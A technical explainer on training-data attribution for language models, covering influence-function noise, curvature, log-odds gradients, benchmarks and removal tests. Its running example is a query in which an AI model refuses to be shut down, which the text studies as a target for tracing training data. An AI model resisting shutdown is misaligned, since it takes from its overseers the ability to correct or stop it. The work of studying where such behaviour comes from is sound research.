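These results concern fine-tuning examples and gradients compared without a curvature correction, so they may not carry over to an EK-FAC ranking of pretraining documents. Format can also be a real cause. Kim and colleagues point out that training on data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. A multiple-choice quiz about geography may have helped a model answer a multiple-choice question about chemistry by teaching it to reply with one letter.

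To measure the influence of content, a researcher can score each document against a second query with the same form and length but different content, and subtract that score from the first. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Any effect a document has equally on both sentences cancels out. For the shutdown query, the natural comparison is an answer of similar length and tone in which the assistant agrees to be shut down. Dialogue transcripts that make any such answer more likely would then lose most of their score, while documents that favour refusing over agreeing would keep theirs.

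### Influence concentrated in a few tokens

A document's gradient is the sum of one term per token, so its score can be split into tokenwise influences, which add up to the whole. Grosse and colleagues noticed that when almost all of a sequence's influence fell on a few tokens, the sequence often looked irrelevant to the query. They measured the concentration with the ratio

L2/L1 = √(Σ aₜ²) / Σ |aₜ|

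where aₜ is the influence of token t. They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3.

For example, two ten-token documents could both score 0.10. In the first, one token contributes 0.091 and the other nine contribute 0.001 each. The absolute values sum to 0.10 and the square root of the summed squares is 0.091, so the ratio of the root to the sum is 0.91 and the rule marks the document as spurious. In the second, every token contributes 0.01. The sum is again 0.10, but the square root is 0.032, so the ratio is 0.32 and the document passes.

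The rule catches only documents whose influence is extremely concentrated. Influence spread evenly over k tokens gives a ratio of 1/√k, so a document with two such tokens fails at 0.71 and one with three passes at 0.58. If one token dominates and the rest of the influence is spread thinly over a long sequence, the ratio is close to that token's share, and the document fails when that token carries more than about two thirds of the total.

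A document can pass the screen even if its score depends on a shared phrase. In one query, a user asks for false information and the assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and has made Nickelback the official government band. The document shown for the 810-million-parameter model is a short post about a Grammy nomination for Nickelback, and its influence is highly concentrated on the words it shares with the answer. Taken literally, its score of 2.57 means that one more copy would make the whole answer 13 times as likely. Nickelback is a rare word, so a text containing it could well make the joke more likely, though perhaps not by that much.

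Grosse and colleagues left open whether the sequences they marked came from errors in the algorithm or from genuine influence. Genuine influence can be confined to a small part of a document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on invented facts, so the source of each fact was known. The causal evidence in the source documents was highly localised, and averaging scores over a whole document obscured it with noise. If a long article states a fact once, and the model learned it from a two-token name, a perfectly accurate tokenwise score could have a ratio of 0.71 and fail the test.

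It makes sense to read the flagged tokens in context before rejecting a document. In Grosse and colleagues' tokenwise scores, the influence of predicting a token appears on the token before it. If a document helps because it contains "President George Washington", the high value may appear on "President", the position from which the model predicts "George". The update at one position also depends on the rest of the sequence, so a high value on a full stop may reflect the whole sentence if the model gathers information about the sentence there. The choice of loss can also change which tokens stand out.

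### The largest of ten million noisy scores

Even if every score were equally reliable, picking the highest ones would favour documents with lucky errors. Suppose that no document has any effect on the query, and that the scores are independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Among N documents, the expected number that score above x is

N × P(Z > x/0.01)

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The largest score should be near the level that one document is expected to exceed, so we set this expression equal to 1. For N = 10 million, the probability must be one in 10 million, which corresponds to 5.2 standard deviations. The largest pure-noise score is therefore about 5.2 × 0.01 = 0.052.

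A document with a real effect of 0.04 is only 4 standard deviations above zero. About 3.2 in 100,000 Gaussian values are higher than that, so roughly 317 documents with no effect would outrank it if its own score were exact. Its own score is noisy too, so it has about a 27 percent chance of reaching the top 20, which starts at about 0.046.

Whether the top of the list is mostly noise depends on how many real causes there are. If only one document has a true effect of 0.04, the top is mostly noise. If 100 documents do, about 12 of them would score above 0.052, along with one document that has no effect. Most of the highest-scoring documents would then be real causes, but their scores would be too high, because documents with positive errors are more likely to reach the top. If a document with a true effect of 0.04 scores 0.055, more than a quarter of that score is noise.

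Heavy tails make this worse, and large gradients can produce them. If errors grow in proportion to the gradient, a document with a gradient ten times the usual length has errors ten times the usual size. Suppose one document in 1,000 has such a gradient. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0105. But 10,000 documents now have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of their scores should be about 0.37, seven times the earlier figure.

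Searching more documents also inflates the largest score more when the noise has a heavy tail. With Gaussian noise, going from 1 million to 10 million documents raises the largest score only from 0.048 to 0.052. If the number of documents scoring above a given level is inversely proportional to the cube of that level, the same increase in documents more than doubles the largest score.

For the shutdown query and two others, Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws with infinite standard deviations, so counting how many standard deviations a score is from the mean doesn't show whether chance could have produced it. But these fits describe the scores as a whole, not just the noise in them, so some of the heavy tail may come from documents with unusually large real effects.

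The noise of 0.01 in this example is an assumption, and anyone using a ranking needs to measure it. Kim and colleagues estimated the noise in their cosines from the 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a benchmark nor a type of answer. They found a standard deviation of 0.008 and treated values within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. The largest value among these pairs was 0.03, while the Gaussian calculation predicts about 0.02. The difference may come from rounding, or from the same datasets appearing in many pairs, but it is a reason to check the actual extremes as well as the standard deviation. The equivalent for a document ranking is to score the same documents against unrelated queries of similar length and see how high the top scores are.

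Searching fewer documents also lowers the highest score that noise can produce. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues used a version of BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words, to pick 10,000 candidates before computing any influence. With 10,000 documents, the largest pure-noise score in the example falls to 0.037, just below the real effect of 0.04. However, the filter removes documents related to the query only in meaning, which Grosse and colleagues considered some of the most interesting. Shared words in the remaining documents also aren't evidence that the ranking is right, because the filter selected documents for those words.

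### A checklist, and the risk of removing real causes

These checks can all be run on a finished ranking if the model and the documents are still available:

1. Score the documents against about 20 unrelated queries in different formats. Flag any document that appears on several of the top lists.
2. Compare the gradient length of each top-ranked document with those of a random sample from the corpus. Recompute the top few hundred with relative influence and flag the documents that drop sharply.
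3. Compare each document with others of similar length, especially if the method scales gradients to length 1.
4. Subtract the score for a contrasting query with the same form and different content. Flag documents whose score mostly disappears.
5. Calculate the L2/L1 ratio. If it is above 2/3, read the tokens around the peak before deciding what the document might have taught the model.
6. Estimate how high noise alone would reach in a search of this size. Treat single documents below that level as unresolved.

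None of these flags is a reason to delete a document from the list. Barshan and colleagues tested this for outliers, using the logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top-ranked training image and retrained with the same random seed. Removing the image ranked first by the plain score changed the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for the image ranked first by θ-relative influence and 0.0048 for the most similar-looking training image. The standard errors were 0.0023 to 0.0027, so the first two figures are too close to separate. The outliers did have a real effect on the test image, about as large as that of the more sensible-looking examples, but they also had about ten times the effect on the rest of the training set.

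Screening can also make a ranking look better than it is. Unless they said otherwise, Grosse and colleagues printed the most influential sequence that passed the L2/L1 rule, so their examples may look relevant partly because the rule removed sequences that did not. For several queries, they also published summaries of the full lists with the concentrated sequences marked, so readers can see what the rule removed.

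The safest approach is to keep the flagged documents as a separate group and include them in any later removal test. If deleting that group changes the output more than deleting random documents of similar length, the flagged documents were contributing to the output.

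## How the loss, the curvature and token averaging change what ranks first

Screening the top of the list can catch documents that rank too high, but not documents that rank too low. In one experiment described below, a text that taught the model the rule behind its answer ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Changing the loss used in the score moved it to 12th.

### Curvature and damping

For the query about measuring inflation, EK-FAC ranked far more keyword matches near the top than the gradient dot product did. The difference follows from what curvature measures. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of each next token. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) explains that for this loss, the Gauss–Newton curvature G is an average of squared gradients computed on next tokens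 drawn from the model's own predictions.

Curvature is high in directions where many documents have large gradients. One such direction might control where commas go. Almost any two English texts have gradients along it, so the dot product of their gradients can be large even if the texts have nothing else in common. Dividing by the curvature shrinks this shared part, so a match in a less common direction counts for more.

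Suppose a model has three weights with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.001, and the query's gradient is (5, 1, 0.2). The first weight affects predictions on nearly every document, and the second on only a few. The third hardly affects any prediction, so its gradients are mostly numerical error. Document A pushes the weights by (10, 0, 0), document B by (2, 8, 0) and document C by (0, 0, 0.05). Only B's content is relevant to the query.

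| Document | Gradient dot product | Curvature, no damping | Damping at a tenth of average curvature | Damping at average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shared direction) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| B (relevant content) | 18 | 8.10 | 1.93 | 0.31 |
| C (numerical error) | 0.01 | 10.00 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The gradient dot product puts A first. Dividing by the curvature alone puts C first, because dividing by 0.001 multiplies a tiny error by 1,000. Damping prevents this by adding λ to every curvature before the division. When λ is a tenth of the average curvature, the setting Grosse and colleagues used, B comes first. When λ is ten times higher, the first two weights count too much alike, and A comes first again.

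Two rankings can therefore both be called EK-FAC and have different documents at the top. Heo and colleagues also set λ to a tenth of the average curvature, whereas the main experiments in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used almost no damping with EK-FAC. That paper's retraining experiment used a hundredth of the average, which worked better on a separate set of facts than the other values the researchers tried. Whether λ scales with each layer also matters, because curvature can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. A single fixed λ may outweigh the curvature in one layer and have almost no effect in another.

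Heo and colleagues provide evidence for using curvature, and their evidence doesn't depend on shared words. They took GPT-2 models trained on 100 random halves of a text dataset and measured how well each method's scores predicted the models' losses on held-out passages. EK-FAC predicted these losses best among the tested methods that can scale to billions of parameters, which included the gradient dot product. GPT-2 is small, but the test compares the scores with actual retraining rather than another formula.

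### A benchmark with known sources

An estimator's misses are easier to see when the model could have learned a fact from only one place. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) for this purpose. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them.

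In the first task, each fact pairs an invented function with an invented answer. For example, f7 returns v7 for every input. The names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the model could not have learned about them in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and range in style from tutorials to annotated unit tests. The queries look like "The output of f7(67) is", and the researchers kept both this wording and all inputs from 1 to 100 out of the documents.

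In the second task, the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. A suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whatever its other properties. The query is about a valise with a combination of properties that no document contains.

The researchers varied the number of documents per fact and, in the function task, sometimes added distractors, which are one-line texts that match the query's wording and end in the right answer token but name a different function. They measured recall, which for a fact with N documents is the share of those documents ranked in the top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

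| Method, function task without distractors | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Distractors cut TRAK's recall to 0.01 or less at every number of documents and cut EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method got above 0.32. BM25 averaged 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on the sorting rules.

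The decline from 1 to 50 documents per fact may be partly due to less repetition. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so a model with one document per fact trained on each document 200 times, and a model with 50 trained on each four times. The low scores may also be partly correct, because each document can have little effect on its own when others state the same fact.

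The models trained with distractors did no better on the queries than those trained without them. With five or more documents per fact, they averaged between 78 and 99 percent correct, compared with 100 percent for the models trained without distractors. This is evidence against the possibility that a distractor is right to rank first because it teaches the model to end such a sentence with an answer token.

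### Why well-learned tokens lose their signal

The researchers trace much of the problem to the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy is −log p. The alternative they tested is the negative log-odds, which compares p with the combined probability of all the other tokens:

L_CE = −log p

L_NLO = −log [p / (1 − p)] = −log p + log(1 − p)

Differentiating both with respect to the weights gives

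∇L_CE = −∇p / p

∇L_NLO = −∇p / p − ∇p / (1 − p) = −∇p / [p(1 − p)]

and therefore

∇L_CE = (1 − p) ∇L_NLO

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy scales the gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token predicted at p = 0.5 keeps half its gradient, and one predicted at p = 0.99 keeps 1 percent. The tokens that state a well-learned fact can be among the most confidently predicted in the document, and then their gradients shrink the most.

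In one sense this is not an error, because training uses cross-entropy, and one more step on the document would change little through a token that already has probability 0.99. But someone who asks where the model learned a fact is asking about earlier steps, when p was still low and the same token produced a large gradient. TracIn captures some of that earlier influence because it uses earlier checkpoints. On the function task, it reached an average recall of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for the gradient dot product at the final weights.

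Summing influence over a whole document can then hide what remains of the fact's influence. Suppose a source document has 240 tokens, about the average length in CATT, and one of them carries the fact. That token has p = 0.99 and an influence of 5 under log-odds, so its influence under cross-entropy is 0.05. The other 239 tokens have p = 0.5, and their influences vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under log-odds or 0.05 under cross-entropy.

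With cross-entropy, the sum of the other tokens has a standard deviation of √239 × 0.05 = 0.77, far larger than the signal of 0.05. With log-odds, the noise rises to 1.55, but the signal is 3.2 times the noise. That is still not quite enough in a corpus of 2,500 documents, because one or two unrelated documents would score as high by chance.

Averaging only the ten highest token scores removes most of the remaining noise. The source document would score about 0.70, and unrelated documents would all score close to 0.21. The same step would help little with cross-entropy, because many irrelevant tokens also score above 0.05.

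### Log-odds gradients and the top ten tokens

The researchers tested the two changes separately and together. They recomputed the documents' gradients with log-odds but left the curvature estimate unchanged. The table shows recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
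|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods and all three settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The highest-scoring tokens also changed as expected. On the function task without distractors, when the gradient dot product used log-odds, the answer token was among a document's top ten positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected from its share of the text. With cross-entropy, it was there 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected.

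Much of the trouble with distractors is that they are short, about 12 tokens compared with roughly 250 for the real documents, and the standard score favours short texts because it averages over tokens. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the gradient dot product from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC from 0.18 to 0.99, without selecting any tokens. If a ranking is full of fragments, it is worth checking whether the score divides by length before trying more elaborate fixes.

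TRAK has a separate problem. It already uses log-odds gradients, but then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, to bring the result back towards cross-entropy. The fine-tuned models had memorised the real documents and fitted the distractors poorly, so this factor was about 0.008 for the real documents and nearly 0.2 for the distractors, which favoured the distractors by more than 20 to 1. Removing the factor raised TRAK's average recall with distractors from 0.00 to 0.24.

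Even with both changes, TrackStar reached only 0.13 with distractors, possibly because it rescales each document's gradient in a way that still favours short texts. The number of tokens to keep must also be chosen, and the sorting rules needed more tokens than the functions did. With a real query, there is no known source on which to tune this number. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens also favours the kind of document that the L2/L1 rule flags as suspicious.

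CATT is also narrower than most uses of a ranking because all its answers are single tokens. Its results do not show how well the methods would work on a paragraph like the shutdown refusal. In a longer completion, the factor 1 − p also applies to the query, so the tokens the model was least likely to produce contribute most to the query's gradient.

The benchmark covers fine-tuning on one task at a time, which made the models worse at other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice test, the original model scored 49.5 percent, and the three fine-tuned models tested scored between 19.7 and 33.9 percent. Another limit is that each fact has distinctive words that appear in both the query and the source documents, so BM25, a text search method, did about as well as the best influence score on the functions and much better on the sorting rules.

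### Retraining without the top-ranked documents

The researchers also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of facts with about 1.56 million short training examples. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and chose 50 facts that it had learned from this training. They then removed up to 11,522 of the top-ranked examples and retrained with eight different seeds. The control models, retrained on all the data with the same seeds, got 86 percent of the 50 facts right on average.

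The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after the largest removal. Standard errors for the three influence methods are 2 to 4 points.

| Method | Published score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |

Log-odds improved every method, so the gains on CATT probably don't come only from how the researchers built that benchmark. Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference, perhaps because the training examples are short. The improvement for TRAK may be overstated, because the researchers ran it on one model, while the published method combines scores from ten.

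Curvature still mattered after the change of loss. Removing examples chosen with EK-FAC caused twice as large a drop as removing the same number chosen with the gradient dot product.

The test also gives reason to doubt recall as a measure of causation. BM25's selection contained 76 percent of the examples that state the 50 facts, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 15 points. EK-FAC's best selection contained 28 percent of those examples, and removing it lowered accuracy by 46 points. Removing every example that states one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so other examples in FTRACE-TREX evidently helped the model reach the answer. Recall is better evidence of causation in CATT, where the model could have learned the invented facts only from the source documents.

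The model learned a pattern rather than a fact from some of those examples. Each fact belongs to a relation, such as a person's place of birth, and removing the log-odds selections also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts with the same relations. Accuracy on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. So a document about someone else's birthplace could be a real cause of the answer, although a reader would probably call it irrelevant.

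### Noise from compressed gradients

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of a single document takes up 16 GB. Most large-scale methods therefore store a compressed version, which adds error. A common approach is to project each gradient onto k random directions. If two gradients have length 1, the error in their estimated dot product has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. With 4,000 directions, that is 0.016, so among 10 million unrelated documents, the highest value from projection noise alone would be around 0.08.

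In the CATT results, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 with 4,000 directions, the width its developers recommend, but only from 0.97 to 0.51 with 126,976. Compression therefore explains a little under half of the drop at 4,000 directions, though using more directions did not help TRAK with distractors.

Heo and colleagues looked for a compression that loses less information. Their method rotates each gradient into the directions that EK-FAC uses, divides each coordinate by the square root of its damped curvature and keeps the directions of highest curvature. It then uses principal component analysis on the training gradients to find the combinations of these coordinates that vary most. For each training gradient, it stores only the sign of each resulting coordinate and one shared magnitude per block of weights. The query's gradient goes through every step except this last one, so it stays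 at full precision.

Storing only signs works well when a gradient's coordinates have similar sizes. The coordinates 9, 1, 1 and 1 all become 3, their average, which greatly changes the gradient's direction, while 3.1, 2.9, 3 and 3 barely change. Heo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the curvature first evens out the sizes. They compared scores from one-bit and 16-bit storage of the same projected gradients on GPT-2, for their own method and four existing ones. The figures are median correlations over 481 queries.

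| Method | 12 KB per document | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra, principal components | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| LoGra, random directions | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

For LoGra and GraSS, extra storage made the agreement worse, and in two cases the correlation became negative. These methods were not designed for one-bit storage, so the results don't fairly represent their normal performance. But they show that a compressed ranking can become useless without visible warning, because the output is still a list of documents ordered by score.

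When tested against retrained GPT-2 models, the new method was more accurate at 96 KB per document than any of the other methods, which used 16-bit storage, at 1,536 KB. The uncompressed gradient takes 162 MB. Retraining the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC instead. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, those that agreed better with EK-FAC's top 20 documents also tended to predict retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the OLMo 2 rankings covered only 1,000 candidate documents, so they don't show how much compression errors would distort the top results of a search through millions.

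### Noise from leaving out layers

Another way to save computation is to take gradients from only some of the model's layers. Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 for using the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors (embeddings). They reasoned that the gradients of different training examples often cancel out in later layers, so a weight there may barely move in training and still contribute large influence scores.

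Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that the amount of cancellation was a poor predictor of which layers work best. They added wrong labels to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, scored the examples using different groups of layers, removed the 30 percent with the lowest scores and retrained. On Mistral 7B, the best groups of layers gave accuracies 10 to 15 percent higher than the worst, which was usually the final classification layer. Early and middle attention layers did best on most tasks.

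The last quarter of the attention layers gave the strongest result for RoBERTa-Large, a smaller and older model, but no combination of layers and method did better than removing examples at random for Llama-3.2 1B. Scores from early, middle and late layers were also only weakly correlated, so rankings from different groups of layers could differ considerably.

Vitel and Chhabra also tried replacing the average over layers with a vote, in which the training examples that score lowest for each layer and each validation example receive votes. On Mistral 7B this improved filtering with TracIn and DataInf but made it worse with cosine similarity. They note that Li and colleagues averaged over all layers to get the poor results discussed earlier. The averaging may explain part of that failure, but finding mislabelled examples for a whole validation set is a different problem from tracing one answer,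 and a vote discards the size of each effect.

Leaving out the middle layers looks especially risky for a query like the shutdown refusal. Grosse and colleagues found that the most abstract influences tended to be concentrated in those layers. A ranking based only on embeddings may favour shared words simply because it omits the layers where a thematic connection would appear.

CATT has a gap of this kind too. Fine-tuning on the functions also trained the embeddings of the new tokens, but the influence scores ignored those weights, so no method in the comparison could attribute anything the model stored there.

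### Rescoring a smaller pool

Repeating a full scan with every combination of settings would take too much compute, but rescoring a few hundred documents is practical. For the 4-billion-parameter model in CATT, scoring 500 documents against 200 queries with EK-FAC and the gradient dot product, using both losses, took about 2.9 hours on one A100 GPU. Computing separate scores for each token would take an estimated 4.8 hours.

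The pool should include documents from outside the top of the original ranking, because rescoring only the top documents can demote a false cause but can't recover a source that the first scan ranked too low. Adding a few hundred documents from a BM25 search can bring such sources back, at least when they share words with the query. A random sample from the corpus shows how high unrelated documents score under each setting. The removal test should include documents that rise to the top only with log-odds, or only with less compression, as well as the original top documents.

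## Telling indirect support from irrelevance

The removal test on FTRACE-TREX suggested that a document can support an answer without stating it. But noise also pushes irrelevant documents to the top of a ranking, and these are hard to tell from indirect support by reading them. It helps to start with cases where researchers know which sentences taught the model something, then look at what else scores highly.

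### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by training two GPT-2-type models for each property of English they chose. They trained one on the whole corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that a filter identified as having the property. They then tested both models on minimal pairs, each consisting of a right and a wrong sentence that differ only in the property. They kept a minimal pair as a query only if the full model gave the right sentence the higher probability and the filtered model did not. For these queries, the removed sentences seem to be why the full model preferred the right sentence, so a good influence score should rank them near the top.

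The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers tested four grammatical properties:

- Existential "there" with a quantifier: "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" is not.
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?" keeps "which" next to its noun, but "Which ran girls?" does not.
- Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not.
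- Reflexives, which must match the subject: "The boy hurt himself" is correct, but "The boy hurt herself" is not.

For each property, they scored 5 million sentences with a gradient dot product, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction. The table shows the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set. All figures except the number of queries are percentages.

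| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Queries kept | Precision, dot product | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

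They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed every sentence that named both entities and, for entities that were not too common, every sentence that named either one. More than half of the facts the full models knew survived this removal, which left 52 facts as queries for the 5.6-billion-token model and 261 for another model trained on Wikipedia. The best precision was 35 percent for the first model and 26 percent for the second, counting only sentences that named both entities.

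Even the lower figures are well above chance, because the removed sentences are rare. Those removed for all the Wikipedia facts together made up 1.2 percent of that corpus. Still, most of the top ten for reflexives and facts came from outside the removed set.

Some of these apparent misses may be errors in the experiment. The researchers checked the wh-island filter by hand and found that it had caught only 62 percent of the sentences it should have. The rest stayed in the corpus, where the filtered model could learn from them, and any that ranked high could be counted as misses.

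Some queries may also have passed the test by luck, since each model was trained only once. On reflexives, 354 pairs were right only in the full model and 103 only in the filtered one. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, about 100 of the 354 have little to do with the removed sentences. The problem looks worse for the Wikipedia facts, where the corresponding counts were 261 and 158. But not all of those 158 are due to chance, since removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can take away a tempting wrong answer to a question about the Czech capital.

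### The rest of the top ten

Sindlinger and colleagues read the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten and found that most of those without the target property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee".

To prefer "himself" to "herself", a model needs to connect "boy" with masculine forms and carry that information past the verb. The sentence "The boy hurt his knee" trains both abilities, so it could help the model choose the right reflexive once it has learned the word "himself" from other sentences. For negative polarity items, the related sentences included some with only a negation and some with only a polarity item.

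Other experiments support the idea that models can learn grammar from indirect evidence. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), models trained on corpora filtered to remove a given construction still did well on tests of it, even though the models and corpora were fairly small. The models must have learned from something other than direct examples, although an imperfect filter could explain part of the result.

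*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) is less encouraging. The researchers added invented words to the training data and varied how closely the sentences containing them resembled the test sentences. The models generally learned from direct examples. When the training sentences had the same structure but different words, the models learned more slowly in about half of the grammatical phenomena and failed in the rest. When the structure also differed, they failed in most. The two results can both be right, because learning how a new word behaves from a few sentences is harder than applying a familiar pattern to familiar words. But they mean that a plausible grammatical link between a document and a query isn't enough to show that the model used it.

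The top ten for facts was more mixed. In K-FAC's rankings for the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences named only one of the fact's two entities and 19 percent named both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22 percent, and most of them also named one of the entities.

A sentence that names only one entity can be a real cause of a correct answer. The test ranks possible answers by probability, so a sentence about French wine could make "France" a more likely answer to any question about countries, including one about Paris. That would help explain why the model answered "France", but not how it learned where Paris is. Readers of a ranking need to decide which of the two they want to know. Sentences that state the fact also matter. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that removing relevant documents suppressed learning. The paper that introduced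 TrackStar found that the best method for retrieving statements of a fact was not the best at finding influential examples.

The fragments are a different problem. Sindlinger and colleagues trace them to scaling gradients to length 1, which favours short texts. "Buenos Aires, October 23." may have a small real effect on a question about Argentina, but it ranks higher than that effect warrants.

Smaller groups contained the relation without the right answer. Between 4 and 9 percent paired a phrase such as "capital of" with a different answer, and 2 to 13 percent contained such a phrase without any of the entities. The FTRACE-TREX results for related facts suggested that such sentences can matter.

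### Subtracting the score for a wrong answer

The precision figures above come from a ranking by influence contrast, which is the score for the right completion minus the score for a wrong one:

contrast(z) = score(z, right completion) − score(z, wrong completion)

Suppose three documents have these scores for the reflexive query:

| Document | "The boy hurt himself" | "The boy hurt herself" | Contrast |
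|---|---|---|---|
| News report of a boy's fall, without pronouns | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| "The boy hurt his knee" | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| "The king dressed himself" | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The ordinary ranking puts the news report first because the report makes any sentence about an injured boy more likely. That influence may be real, but it doesn't make "himself" more likely relative to "herself". The contrast removes that influence and puts the document about the king first.

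The subtraction isn't always necessary. Ranking by the right completion alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but much worse results than subtracting for reflexives and negative polarity items. A practical test is to compute both rankings. If they differ a lot, the one without subtraction probably reflects what the right and wrong completions have in common.

The choice of wrong completion also matters. Comparing "himself" with "herself" tests gender, while comparing it with "themselves" tests number, and a document may help with only one. A free-text answer has no single opposite, so for the shutdown refusal it would make sense to write several agreeing answers and trust the documents that keep a high contrast against all of them.

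A high contrast can also come from shared words. BM25 found removed reflexive sentences with 100 percent precision, because subtracting its score for "The boy hurt herself" leaves only the word "himself". K-FAC also favoured the exact word. In the largest model, 96 percent of the reflexive sentences it found contained the same reflexive as the query.

Precision on reflexives was higher for the model trained on 68 million tokens than for the largest model. But the small model did slightly better on reflexives when trained without the filtered sentences than when trained on all the data, 61.7 percent compared with 58.1. There is no sign that it had learned the agreement rule from those sentences, so its higher precision may only mean that sentences with "himself" make that word more likely. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that larger models draw on more related constructions, which would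 lower precision without making the influence scores less accurate.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses a similar target on a larger scale. It ranked every sentence in a training corpus by its influence on a model's preferences between right and wrong sentences, for 15 grammatical phenomena and five models. Most of the top 60,000 sentences were indirect evidence. Grammatically similar phenomena shared twice as much of this evidence as unrelated ones. Irrelevant sentences that ranked high by chance would not produce that pattern, and researchers can detect it without judging individual sentences.

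### Aiming at a concept instead of a text

Documents can also look irrelevant because the query contains more than the behaviour someone wants to explain. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and extreme opinions. When asked about getting revenge, the model recommended using a weapon, but it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws.

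To see what kind of training data had influenced this answer, they grouped the examples using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable topics. With the standard influence score, the top features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

The legal examples may have been real causes, because the standard score measures what made the whole text more likely, and part of the text was about laws and privacy. The culinary examples are harder to explain. We learn little from either group about why the model encouraged violence.

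Kowal and colleagues changed the target of the score. In place of the completion's log-probability, they used

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the model's internal activity at one layer as it processes the text x, and v is a direction in that activity associated with a trait, in this case "evil". The score then estimates how much each training example strengthened the trait while the model processed this text. The top features for the revenge answer became slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and criminality, and they came mainly from the extreme half of the data.

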